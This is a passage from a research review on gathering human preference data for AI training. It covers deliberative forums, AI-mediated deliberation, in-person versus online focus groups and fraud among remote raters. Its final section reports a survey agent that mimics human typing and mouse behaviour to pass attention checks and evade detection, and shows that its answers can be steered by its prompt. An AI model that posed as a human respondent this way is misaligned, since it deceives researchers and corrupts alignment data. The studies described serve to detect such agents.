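The two groups were not perfectly comparable. YouGov first interviewed about 16,000 people, then assigned the roughly 5,500 interested ones to either the event or the control group. Only 39% of those invited to the event took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more curious about them, or more open to persuasion, than people who only fill in a questionnaire.

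In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 proposals before the event. Five of the eight significant German differences concern these proposals. On four of the five, the participants moved towards the controls' initial view. On romantic use, for example, the participants rose from 3.77 to 4.31, while the controls stayed at about 4.83. On the fifth, which concerned using chatbots in relationships without the other person knowing, the participants hardly moved and the controls moved towards them. If the initial gaps were partly due to chance, a second survey would have narrowed them even without an event.

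The control group accounts for the effects of answering the same survey twice and of news between the surveys, but not for the briefing materials, the experts or the extra time. The forum therefore measures the effect of the whole weekend. A second control group that read the briefings and watched the experts without talking to anyone would come much closer to isolating the effect of discussion.

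Experience with chatbots may also have changed people's views. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% before the event to 71.3% after it. Someone who tried one that week might have become more or less worried about its use of past conversations because of that experience rather than the discussion.

Participants learned something, but perhaps less than the phrase "informed opinion" suggests. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to produce false or nonsensical statements) rose by 15.6 to 20.5 percentage points. The share of Americans who correctly identified how chatbots work rose from 29.5% to 37.3%, while in Brazil it fell slightly, from 38.2% to 36.5%. None of the four countries had a majority who answered this question correctly after the event.

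### Later forums

The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A control group of 1,033 people again answered only the two surveys, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants preferred that an agent remember their habits only if they had opted in, and they were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without making clear what they are doing. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of participants in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Hands-on experience could therefore explain some of the changes here too.

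There were at least three more polls in late 2025:

- **AI glasses.** Meta gives a total of 550 participants in India and the United States for a forum on wearable AI.
- **AI agents.** Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum with 503 people in the same two countries. Participants were cautious about using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user has to give final approval. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft also took part in organising it, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced a follow-up for 2026 with more companies.
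- **AI regulation.** The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. It concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for instance in housing and healthcare, and not chatbots.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports results for the 319 American participants in the forum on glasses. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell only from 18.2% to 16.0%, because most new opponents had been undecided or in the middle. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, while the share who wanted no rules for glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. The average rating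 of glasses that ask permission before recording hardly changed, from 5.57 to 5.61. These figures do not subtract the changes in the forum's control group.

One question asked at several forums shows how quickly the results can go out of date. In 2023, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 49.8% before the event to 54.4% afterwards. In 2025, it rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. The starting share fell by 11.6 points between the two forums, more than the share rose during either one. The forums had different samples and subjects, so the fall may not entirely reflect a change in public opinion. But a developer who trains a model on considered preferences from 2023 should not assume that a new group would still reach them.

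Views of AI's impact became more positive in all ten national samples for which the lab reports this measure, by between 1.1 points (South Africa) and 11.8 points (Turkey). Participants may have learned about uses of AI that they liked. They may also have warmed to AI because they spent hours at an event that an AI company helped to organise. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which makes one-sided information less likely, but a control group that stays at home can't rule out the second explanation.

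Participants in these forums judged policies rather than AI answers. Someone who supports chatbots being "inoffensive by default" may still prefer the blunter of two real answers. As the PRISM results suggested, people's stated principles may not predict their choices.

### When an AI model mediates

Tessler and colleagues (2024) used an AI system called the Habermas Machine to help groups find common ground. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), participants write their opinions, a language model drafts possible group statements, and a reward model predicts which ones people will endorse. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. In tests with over 5,700 people, more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those from human mediation, and groups were less polarised afterwards.

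The comparison with human mediators tests who should write the statement, not whether discussion improves judgement. The participants did not have a discussion in the usual sense, since they sent their opinions and criticisms to the system. A fall in polarisation could come from reading a well-written summary of the other side, from having time to think, or from a wish to agree with what looks like the group's position.

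Several critics object to using endorsement as the goal. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas, after whom the system is named, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Zaghouani concludes from these criticisms that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must also be able to trace how the system used their contributions and challenge the result.

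A statement can also win endorsement by being vague. Nearly everyone could accept "A chatbot should respect each user's background", including people who disagree about whether the chatbot may guess that background from the user's spelling. The statement would score well, but the developer would learn nothing from it about what the chatbot should do.

The AI mediator's group statements in Tessler's study included dissenting views and did not simply follow the majority. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI mediator will ignore minorities. It does not meet the demand that people be able to see what happened to their own contributions, and it does not show whether anyone reasoned better.

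Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, proposes measuring reasoning more directly with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "people should know when a machine is guessing", and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate and how strongly their policy rankings correlate. The index depends on the gap between these two correlations:

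Index = 1 − 2 × average gap across all pairs

Suppose two people's views of the considerations have a correlation of 0.8, but their policy rankings have a correlation of only 0.2. The gap is 0.6 and the index is −0.2. They seem to share concerns but want different policies, and it's unclear why. If a discussion brings out a disagreement they had not noticed, the correlations might become 0.4 and 0.3, and the index would rise to 0.8. They would still disagree about policy, but that disagreement would be consistent with their differing views of the considerations.

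Researchers have tested the index in 19 deliberations on the scale of a citizens' assembly, and Flechtner reports that it reliably rises when deliberation succeeds. However, a group whose members all came to share the same prejudice could also score highly. Flechtner's own evidence comes from 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI models. These discussions were as respectful and well justified as human ones, but the index rose only slightly, and the models started with about a third of the diversity of opinion found in human assemblies. This is a reason not to replace human participants with AI models, but it is not evidence about how well Tessler's human participants reasoned.

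Experiments with live groups provide better evidence that people can like a process that has not improved the outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people recruited through Prolific worked in groups of three to divide money between three charities. In each of three rounds, they privately proposed a division, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately proposed again. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator and two with different kinds of AI facilitator, in random order.

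The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. They most often said this was because it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than without it. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues had not planned to test for this effect, so the result needs confirmation from other researchers. If it holds, a developer who uses an AI model to run discussions about how AI should behave may collect preferences that the model has partly shaped.

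This design holds information, time and repeated rating constant, because every group had the same discussion period and every participant gave two ratings per round. It isolates the effect of the facilitator well, but it can't show the effect of discussion because every round included discussion. Groups also had a reason to agree in every condition, because those with more consensus had more influence over how the researchers divided a real $7,200 donation.

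### How large the effects are

The studies measure effects in different units, so only a rough comparison is possible:

| Kind of question | What changed | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of words | Disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items, with guidelines | 22.2% lower |
| Toxicity of comments | Disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items, with guidelines | 11.2% lower |
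| Principles for chatbots, United States | Average rating from 0 to 10, beyond controls | Typically 0.25, at most 0.60 |
| Principles for chatbots, Brazil | Average rating from 0 to 10, beyond controls | At most 1.15 |
| Money for charities | Share given to certain charities, with an AI facilitator | Up to 5.5 percentage points |

Guidelines helped about half as much with toxicity as with word similarity. This may be because a rule can settle what "similar" means for a task, but people who disagree about toxicity may also disagree about what is acceptable to say. With only five disputed items per task, the difference could also be due to chance.

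The forum results are more useful to a developer choosing a method because they measure how far a large sample's average moves. In the earlier calculation, 44 discussants gave a better estimate of the public's considered average than 1,500 lone raters only if discussion would move the average by more than about 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. The typical American change of 0.25 equals 2.5 points on that scale. Across all four countries, the change exceeded 5.2 points in 19 of 140 comparisons, excluding a question about how often a chatbot should identify itself, which offered options instead of a rating. Chance probably inflated some of those 19 changes.

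For most of these principles, a large sample of people rating alone would have estimated the average considered opinion better than a focus-group study the size of Bergman's. The main exceptions include the use of personal data without consent, where the Brazilian average moved by more than 11 points. The comparison is only approximate, because a weekend with experts may change opinions more than a 90-minute discussion, and opinions about specific AI answers may be easier or harder to change than opinions about general principles. An average can also stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions.

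A developer can't know in advance which questions will behave like the one about personal data. A small pilot that collects ratings before and after discussion would detect only the largest shifts. Under the earlier assumptions, the estimated change with 44 people would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the pilot would clearly show a shift of 11 points but not one of 2.5 points.

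## Comparisons of meeting in person and meeting online

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum changed some of their opinions after deliberating by video, so deliberation can have an effect online, though it might work better in person. No known study has tested this for AI preference data by having matched groups judge the same answers in person and online, and the two chatbot studies that included in-person sessions changed other things at the same time. The direct evidence comes from health research and political science. Much of it compares talking in person with typing, which is a bigger change than moving the same conversation to video.

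### One moderator and four ways to meet

*Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* (Guest, Namey and colleagues, 2020) reports the most careful comparison, conducted in North Carolina in 2016 and 2017. The researchers asked 171 women about medical risk in pregnancy, with a focus on the Zika virus. They held 24 focus groups and 48 individual interviews, divided equally between four modes: in person, by video, by live text chat, and in writing over several days (on a message board for groups, by email for interviews). The same researcher ran every session and asked the same open questions in the same order.

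The first 15 women to enrol went into the in-person pool, the next 15 into the video pool, and so on in rotation. A computer picked two women at random from each pool for interviews, leaving 13 for a focus group. Rotation is weaker than random assignment, but the women could not choose how they took part. Most were white and well educated, and all had internet access and could type, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with computers.

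Analysts labelled 85 themes in the transcripts, and the table includes their counts. The results on disagreement and comfort come from the same focus groups and were reported in *How does qualitative data collection modality affect disclosure of sensitive information* (Namey, Guest and colleagues, 2021). The averages per group come from FHI 360's *What's mode got to do with it?*, an account by the moderator.

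| | In person | Video | Live chat | Message board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes across all six groups | 80 | 75 | 79 | 77 |
| Average themes per group | 56 | 47 | 47 | 56 |
| Groups in which someone dissented about abortion | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Participants who gave no view on abortion | 0 of 27 | 6 of 33 | 4 of 33 | 8 of 38 |
| Felt "very comfortable" answering | 85% | 23% | 81% | 83% |

The average video group raised nine fewer themes than the average in-person group. The differences in themes between modes were not statistically significant, but with six groups per mode, the study could detect only large differences. When each mode's six groups were combined, the gap shrank to five themes, and most of the themes missing from either mode were rare overall. If the gap is real, it would matter most to a developer who can afford only one or two groups.

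### Talking and typing

People in online groups tend to use fewer words, but they do not seem to express fewer ideas. *Information Retrieval in Face-To-Face and Online Focus Groups* (Chai, Barrios and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies that used both formats. In the ten with comparable data on words per person in live groups, the median was 429 online and 735 in person. Nine studies counted ideas per group. The median was 48 online and 54 in person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

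The word counts mix different media. Six of the ten online formats were text, three were video and one was audio. People speak at about 150 words a minute and type at about 40, as Guest and colleagues point out, so typing could account for much of the gap. In their study, word counts for in-person and video groups did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for group size.

*Comparing In-Person and Remote Qualitative Data Collection Methods for Data Quality* (Roberts, Onuegbu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 studies of interviews and focus groups, 14 of them carried out under pandemic restrictions. It too concluded that remote sessions usually produce similar themes in fewer words. In one of the newer studies, Marshall and colleagues (2023) interviewed people about photographs. This is close to what AI preference research requires, because participants responded to material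 in front of them. The interviews lasted about as long by video as in person.

Newer studies disagree about whether people respond to each other as much on video. *Changes in Participant Interactions* (de Souza, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) compared in-person and video groups in end-of-life research. Roberts and colleagues cite it as finding that participants may interact less online while the moderator plays a larger role. Stehr and colleagues (2023), cited by Chai and colleagues, reported more interaction on video. Less interaction would harm deliberation more than fewer words would, because a group whose members speak only to the moderator is much like a series of short interviews.

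### Disagreement and private matters

In the North Carolina study, the content of the discussions differed most in how often people contradicted each other. When the moderator asked how Zika affected their views on abortion, someone disagreed with an earlier speaker in 10 of the 12 text groups but only 4 of the 12 groups whose members could see each other.

Women in the in-person groups may have kept their disagreement to themselves, or they may have agreed. Their groups were also smaller, so there were fewer people to dissent. All the women had stated their position on abortion in a survey beforehand, so Namey and colleagues could have checked whether those with minority views stayed quiet, but they do not report doing so. The numbers are also small, and the contrast between one in-person group and five chat groups, taken alone, is not significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test,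 p ≈ 0.08).

Everyone in the in-person groups answered the abortion question, while 18 of the 104 online participants did not. Chance could explain this too, but both results would make sense if meeting in person pressures people to say something and to avoid contradicting anyone. If so, a developer who asks an in-person group how a chatbot should discuss abortion might hear more agreement than exists. The video format, hidden names and private ratings in *STELA* may have made dissent easier.

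Evidence that people reveal more about themselves online is mixed. In every mode of the North Carolina study, at least five of the six groups included an unprompted disclosure, most often about drinking alcohol during pregnancy or taking medication for a mental health condition. *In-Person Versus Online Focus Group Discussions* (Woodyatt, Finneran and Stephenson, 2016) compared two online and two in-person groups of gay and bisexual men who discussed violence by intimate partners. The themes overlapped heavily, but the men were more candid online, and one theme on a sensitive topic came up only there. With two groups of each kind, one outspoken participant could be responsible for that theme. The study's abstract reports that the online groups produced more words, but Roberts and colleagues list it among the studies in which in-person groups did.

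Several other studies in their review found that participants disclosed more in remote sessions, though this depends on where participants are and whom they trust. Women in Pakistan who were their families' breadwinners spoke more openly when a researcher met them at work. Mothers from Arabic-speaking backgrounds were also less inhibited in person, perhaps because they were away from their relatives. In studies in Nigeria and South Africa, some participants doubted that online conversations were confidential.

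### Why video groups felt less comfortable

The North Carolina results do not fit the common explanation that online discussion is weaker because it lacks body language. Women in the text groups could not see anyone, yet they felt about as comfortable as those who met in person. The video groups differed more. A 2013 study by Gothberg and colleagues, described by Roberts and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Telephone groups came close to in-person groups on linguistic signs of depth, such as the use of conjunctions, while video groups had fewer. These signs are a crude measure of depth, but if visual cues were essential, the telephone groups should have done worst.

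Participants and researchers suggested more specific causes of the discomfort. The picture froze and the sound cut out. Participants in the video groups couldn't chat beforehand, as people who arrive early in a conference room do, because the sound came on only when the moderator was ready to start. Some women disliked seeing themselves on screen, and one said that "seeing the other participants made me more nervous to be open". Two thirds of the women in individual video interviews felt very comfortable, so the discomfort seems to come from combining video with a group. A moderator could open the call early and let people hide their own image. The discomfort may also have lessened since 2017, as video meetings have become far more familiar.

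Distraction is another possible cause. In *Virtual Versus In-Person Focus Groups* (Rupert, 2017), five of 13 video participants and two of 11 chat participants had someone else nearby. *Insights for conducting real-time focus groups online using a web conferencing service* describes interruptions from phones and children, and much slower conversation, although the researchers felt that people interacted about as well as they would in person. These findings don't show how much distraction changes what people say.

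In a typed discussion, everybody can contribute at once, so a talkative member cannot hold the floor. The few studies in Chai and colleagues' review that examined participation found it more even online, whereas a few people often dominated in-person groups. But many of the observations about interaction came from the discussion sections of papers, with no explanation of how the researchers had measured it. More even participation can also make the exchange less coherent. In an online chat group about AIDS that Graffigna and Bosio studied in 2006, participants talked past each other until one complained of being lost.

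An experiment by Underhill and Olmsted (2003) came closer to isolating these mechanisms. It compared ordinary discussion with groups that typed in the same room, where they could see and hear each other, and groups whose members typed in isolation. The formats produced similar ideas, so neither typing nor separation seems to stop people from having ideas, at least on the subject they discussed.

### In-person and online deliberation about politics

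Studies of citizen deliberation measure whether people learn and change their minds, which focus groups in health research usually do not measure. Grönlund, Strandberg and Himmelroos (2009), in *The challenge of deliberative democracy online*, surveyed a random sample of adults in Finland and invited them to a one-day event about whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. Participants received impartial information, questioned experts and talked in 12 groups of about a dozen people. The researchers later repeated the experiment online, examined knowledge and opinions about energy in both versions, and found "considerable resemblance" in the outcomes.

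The online version came later, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to meet in person or online, and events in between could have affected only the online group. The similar results could mean that discussion works equally well in both settings, or that the information and the experts produced most of the effect in both, in which case the quality of the discussion would hardly matter.

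*Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, 2004) provides a second comparison, between face-to-face and online deliberative polls. Stanford University's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* reports that the online results closely matched those of the parallel face-to-face event. According to Participedia, a website about public participation, the early online polls ran live and participants used microphones, so the online format was more like a conference call than a chat room. Fishkin helped design the online version of his own method, so a replication by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

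Surveys of people who have already deliberated are less useful for this purpose. *Online versus face-to-face deliberation* (Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini, 2012) used a national sample of Americans, but respondents had chosen where to deliberate, so a difference between the online and in-person groups could come from the kind of person who prefers each venue.

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that the evidence for moderated discussion reducing polarisation came from face-to-face events, and investigates whether an online format that uses AI can also reduce it. Meta's forums had no in-person version, so they can't show whether meeting in person would have produced larger or different changes.

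### Attendance and cost

People may be more likely to attend a meeting if it is in person. Rupert compared two in-person, two video and two chat groups for people with type 2 diabetes. One firm recruited 16 people for each format, using a different recruiter for each. Of these, 15 attended in person, 13 by video and 11 by chat. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Roberts and colleagues also found that some remote studies, especially text-based ones, lost more participants.

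Absences raise the cost per participant. Rupert's groups cost an average of $2,576 in person, $2,750 by video and $2,000 by chat. Per attendee, that is about $343, $423 and $364, which makes the in-person groups the cheapest.

In the North Carolina study, FHI 360 put the average cost at $872 for an in-person group and $1,595 for a video group. The video groups cost more mainly because of the platform's hosting fee and transcription. The in-person figure rose to $1,672 when the researchers added the estimated cost of a flight, a hotel night and meals. Both studies paid for commercial platforms before the pandemic, and a developer that already has a secure video service would avoid most of the hosting fee. The comparison today probably depends more on whether anyone has to travel than on the 2017 prices.

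### How much the room itself adds

The North Carolina study can also help separate the effect of discussion from that of good questions, because a computer randomly assigned participants to groups or interviews. All 85 themes came up in both the groups and the interviews. In person, 12 interviews produced 77 themes and six groups produced 80.

Group members were not clearly more forthcoming about private matters than interviewees. A third of the women interviewed (16 of 48) volunteered something sensitive. If women in groups did so at the same rate and independently of each other, about 87% of five-person groups, or 1 − (2/3)^5, would include at least one disclosure. The actual share of groups with a disclosure was between 83% and 92%, depending on which of the study's figures is correct.

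For finding out what concerns people have, most of the benefit of an in-person focus group seems to come from open questions and a moderator who follows up on the answers. Meeting in person added little that these studies could detect. Discussion also added few themes, but counting themes cannot show whether discussion changed anyone's mind. The political studies that could measure this found similar results in person and online.

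A developer might still have good reasons to hold sessions in person. Some participants have no privacy at home or distrust online calls, and strangers may warm to each other faster in person. Video is better for people who cannot easily travel. Text chat is a poor substitute for either if participants need to exchange reasons at length, but it may be the best way to find out whether a group that seems to agree really does.

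The findings about themes probably carry over fairly well to projects like *STELA*, which turned participants' remarks into rules. They reveal much less about ratings of AI answers, which none of these studies collected. A direct test would randomly assign people to discuss the same answers in a room or by video, with the same moderators, and compare how far their private ratings moved. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, each venue would need about

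n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the change ÷ difference)² × design effect

If the standard deviation is 16 points and the design effect is 1.9, as assumed earlier, a study would need about 300 people in each venue to detect a 5-point difference between venues on a 100-point scale. It would need about 1,200 in each to detect a difference of 2.5 points, which was the typical effect of the whole 2023 forum on American participants.

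## Whether remote respondents are people answering for themselves

Meeting in person made little measurable difference to what people said, but it lets organisers see who is answering. A developer who buys ratings online receives clicks and text from an account, but the person they meant to hire may not have produced them.

Remote responses can misrepresent who is answering in three ways. A real person may copy the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. An AI agent, a program that reads and clicks through web pages by itself, may pose as a person. Or a person may answer honestly but lie about who they are, for example to qualify for a study of a group they don't belong to.

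### How each problem damages preference data

If raters let a chatbot pick the better answer, the dataset records the chatbot's choices as human ones, and the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences. Developers sometimes use AI feedback on purpose, as in Constitutional AI, but then they know which choices came from a model.

Models' preferences can differ a lot from people's. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product, paper or film. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed their data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that, for products, the models chose the machine-written text more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The models did not detectably favour their own writing over other models' (estimated difference 1.9 points, 95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). If that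 holds for other tasks, raters who use different chatbots will not cancel out each other's bias towards machine-written text.

In RLHF, a model has usually written both answers, so a rater who delegates the choice to a model would not get a result decided by a preference for machine-written text alone, but other preferences that models share could decide it. Nearly all the models tested for Community Alignment leaned towards secular and self-expression values, so delegated choices might make the preferences of people with traditional values harder to detect in the data.

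Agents could have the same effect on a larger scale, and their owners can also steer them. False identities instead attach real preferences to the wrong group. If someone in Nairobi rates answers through an account registered in Spain, the developer will count that person's preferences as Spanish. This may hardly affect an overall average, but it can ruin a comparison between countries.

The size of the error in an average depends on the share c of ratings that are not what they seem:

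Error in the average = c × (average of the false ratings − average of the genuine ones)

If false ratings average 20 points higher than genuine ones on a 100-point scale, then 1% false ratings would raise the overall average by 0.2 points, less than the standard error of 0.6 for 1,500 lone raters. A share of 16% would raise it by 3.2 points, and a share of 41% by 8.2.

Reward models seem to tolerate a small share of bad labels. Wu (2026) had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal in models with up to 2 billion parameters (*Aligning to Illusions*). But the usual accuracy measure barely changed, so a developer relying on it might not notice the damage.

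### An agent that passes attention checks

Survey researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", to catch careless people and simple scripts. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to test whether such checks still work. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a general prompt of about 500 words. Westwood gave it a new persona for each run, with an age, income, education and home state, and the agent recorded its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed one key at a time with plausible mistakes.

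The agent attempted 20 attention checks 300 times each and passed 99.8% of the time, with 10 errors in 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for an AI model but too hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution exactly. This is consistent with its instructions to imitate human limits.

Adding one sentence to the agent's prompt could change its answers. The agent named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of runs without the added sentence, and in 11.7% when instructed never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. A company that wanted chatbots to describe its products favourably could try the same method on preference data, though it would first need accounts on the platform.

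Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do when its owner gives it a survey, but not how many agents are taking surveys, which Westwood acknowledges nobody had measured precisely. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent on a managed platform would also need a credible account, a believable history across many studies, and a way past checks on its device. They also object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, which prevents others from testing it. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it.

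### Two estimates of how common agents are

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys and got very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues) draws on 5,200 respondents recruited from 10 platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues) uses 893 responses from seven platforms, plus responses from 211 people who took the same survey in person.

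| | Gordon and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Software that looks for signs of an automated environment | Failing any of five tests, including typing patterns and hidden instructions |
| Flagged on Mechanical Turk | 11–16% | 41.0% |
| Flagged on other platforms | 1% or less | From 6.0% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
| Flagged in person | Not tested | 2.4% |
| Funding | Prolific | Main text names no funder; the researchers work at universities |

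Much of the gap probably arises because the tests detect different things. Prolific's software checks whether a program is operating the survey. A person who pastes in ChatGPT's reply to a question should pass, because they are operating the survey themselves. In the other study, the typing test flags some kinds of pasting. Another test hides an instruction in transparent text, which a person would not see but would pass on to a chatbot by copying the whole page. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who break the rules could account for some of the online failures, so their figures are better read as the share of suspicious responses than as the share of agents.

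Combining five tests also flags more people than any single test. On Prolific, typing patterns alone flagged 1.5% of respondents, while all five tests together flagged 6.0% (12 of 200). The five tests flagged five of 211 in-person participants, and the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. The in-person rate may also be lower than the rate for honest people working at home, because research assistants ran the in-person sessions and participants had less opportunity to look things up or paste text.

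The samples differed too. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the Prolific-funded study used people with high approval ratings, which would keep out accounts that had already caused trouble. The other study had only 76 to 205 respondents per platform, so its per-platform figures are imprecise.

Either study could have missed AI agents. In a trial, Prolific's software correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five agents, each run 25 times, so the trial is little evidence of how well the software would detect other agents. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the tests never detected it. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while each survey paid only $1. People are therefore unlikely to use such agents just to collect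 the fee, but someone who wants to influence the results might.

Prolific sells access to respondents, so it benefits from a finding that agents are rare. Two of the researchers are its employees and a third is a former adviser. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not given them access to the software. His objection is fair, and it resembles the one Rothschild and colleagues raised about his own code. CloudResearch, a competitor, also reports a low figure, saying in Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* that it has begun to detect fully autonomous agents, at less than 0.1% of its traffic.

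Both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk. Gordon and colleagues think most of the responses they flagged there came from old-fashioned scripts, because the answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. By contrast, AI agents that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure of quality. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figures are now relevant mainly to older datasets and to developers who already have accounts.

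### AI help with text and with clicks

Many more people use a chatbot for some of their answers than have one complete a whole survey. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use at least once, and some of the others may have missed it. These figures don't show what share of answers involved AI.

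Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a respondent copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, these criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. With only four people flagged on Prolific, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

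These signs are not proof. Some people write in another program and paste the result, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random. About 41% of all the Mechanical Turk workers also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, suspected AI answers typically raised four themes, while the others raised one. Yet only 11.1% of the suspected AI answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. A developer who drafted rules from the explanations in a dataset such as *CoVal* could end up with a long list of sensible concerns that few participants had, and underestimate the one they cared about most.

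Rates of AI use for free-text answers don't carry over directly to clicks on a preferred answer. Copying two long answers into a chatbot takes more effort than clicking on one of them, so a lazy rater may guess instead. Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4% of the people they suspected of using AI passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, although every chatbot they tried answered it correctly. Many of the suspected users had probably used AI for the writing but clicked carelessly themselves. Such people would add noise to preference data without adding a model's preferences.

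The best evidence on clicks comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and checked whether it had supplied answers while each person was working on a study. It had done so at least once for 68% of them, but in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The rate did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

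About half of the AI-assisted submissions (52.6%), or about 0.5% of all submissions, involved a choice, rating or other fixed-format answer. This category also includes quiz answers and calculations, so participants probably let ChatGPT choose between two options on a matter of opinion even less often. But AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so a long preference task such as PRISM may attract more of it than a typical survey.

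The 1% figure could be too low because it covers only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of these people also used another AI service at least monthly. People who cheat a lot may also be less willing to share their chat histories. On the other hand, the sample did not include people who rarely use ChatGPT. Support for the study came from university, foundation and state research funds, including Schmidt Sciences, not from a survey platform.

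Of the 408 people, 21 produced 64% of the assisted submissions. This concentration limits the harm to a dataset like PRISM, in which each person contributes only a little, but in a small team of full-time annotators, one habitual user could affect thousands of comparisons.

Platforms do little to discourage AI use. Of the AI-assisted submissions that researchers approved or rejected, 60 were ones where they had clearly prohibited AI, and they paid for all 60. Prolific's check for AI-assisted answers covers only free text. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a newer check that covers every type of question, but it is designed to detect agents and is unlikely to flag a person who reads ChatGPT's answer and selects the matching option. Speed is also a poor clue. Of the researchers who had noticed AI use, 64% took fast completion as a sign of it, but the people Xu and Malkin suspected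 of using AI typically took longer than others.

### People who lie about who they are

Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, spent years investigating Mechanical Turk accounts that other researchers had dismissed as bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes what his team found between 2018 and 2023. When the team showed suspicious respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine. The team then invited people to video interviews and met real people, many with limited English, who were trying to earn money from surveys meant for Americans. They also tended to answer yes to questions, possibly to qualify for more studies.

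A similar trade exists in AI training work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that offer verified accounts for Prolific and for Outlier, a company that hires people to train AI models. A resident of a richer country supplies an identity document and a phone number. Someone elsewhere does the work through an internet connection that appears to be in that country, and the two split the pay. A worker in Kenya told the reporters that the Canadian owner of an account gave him 50% of the pay.

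AlgorithmWatch did not establish how common this is. Some of the sellers are swindlers, and the reporters paid one $100 and never received an account. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts. Another Kenyan contact complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the checks evidently catch some of this activity.

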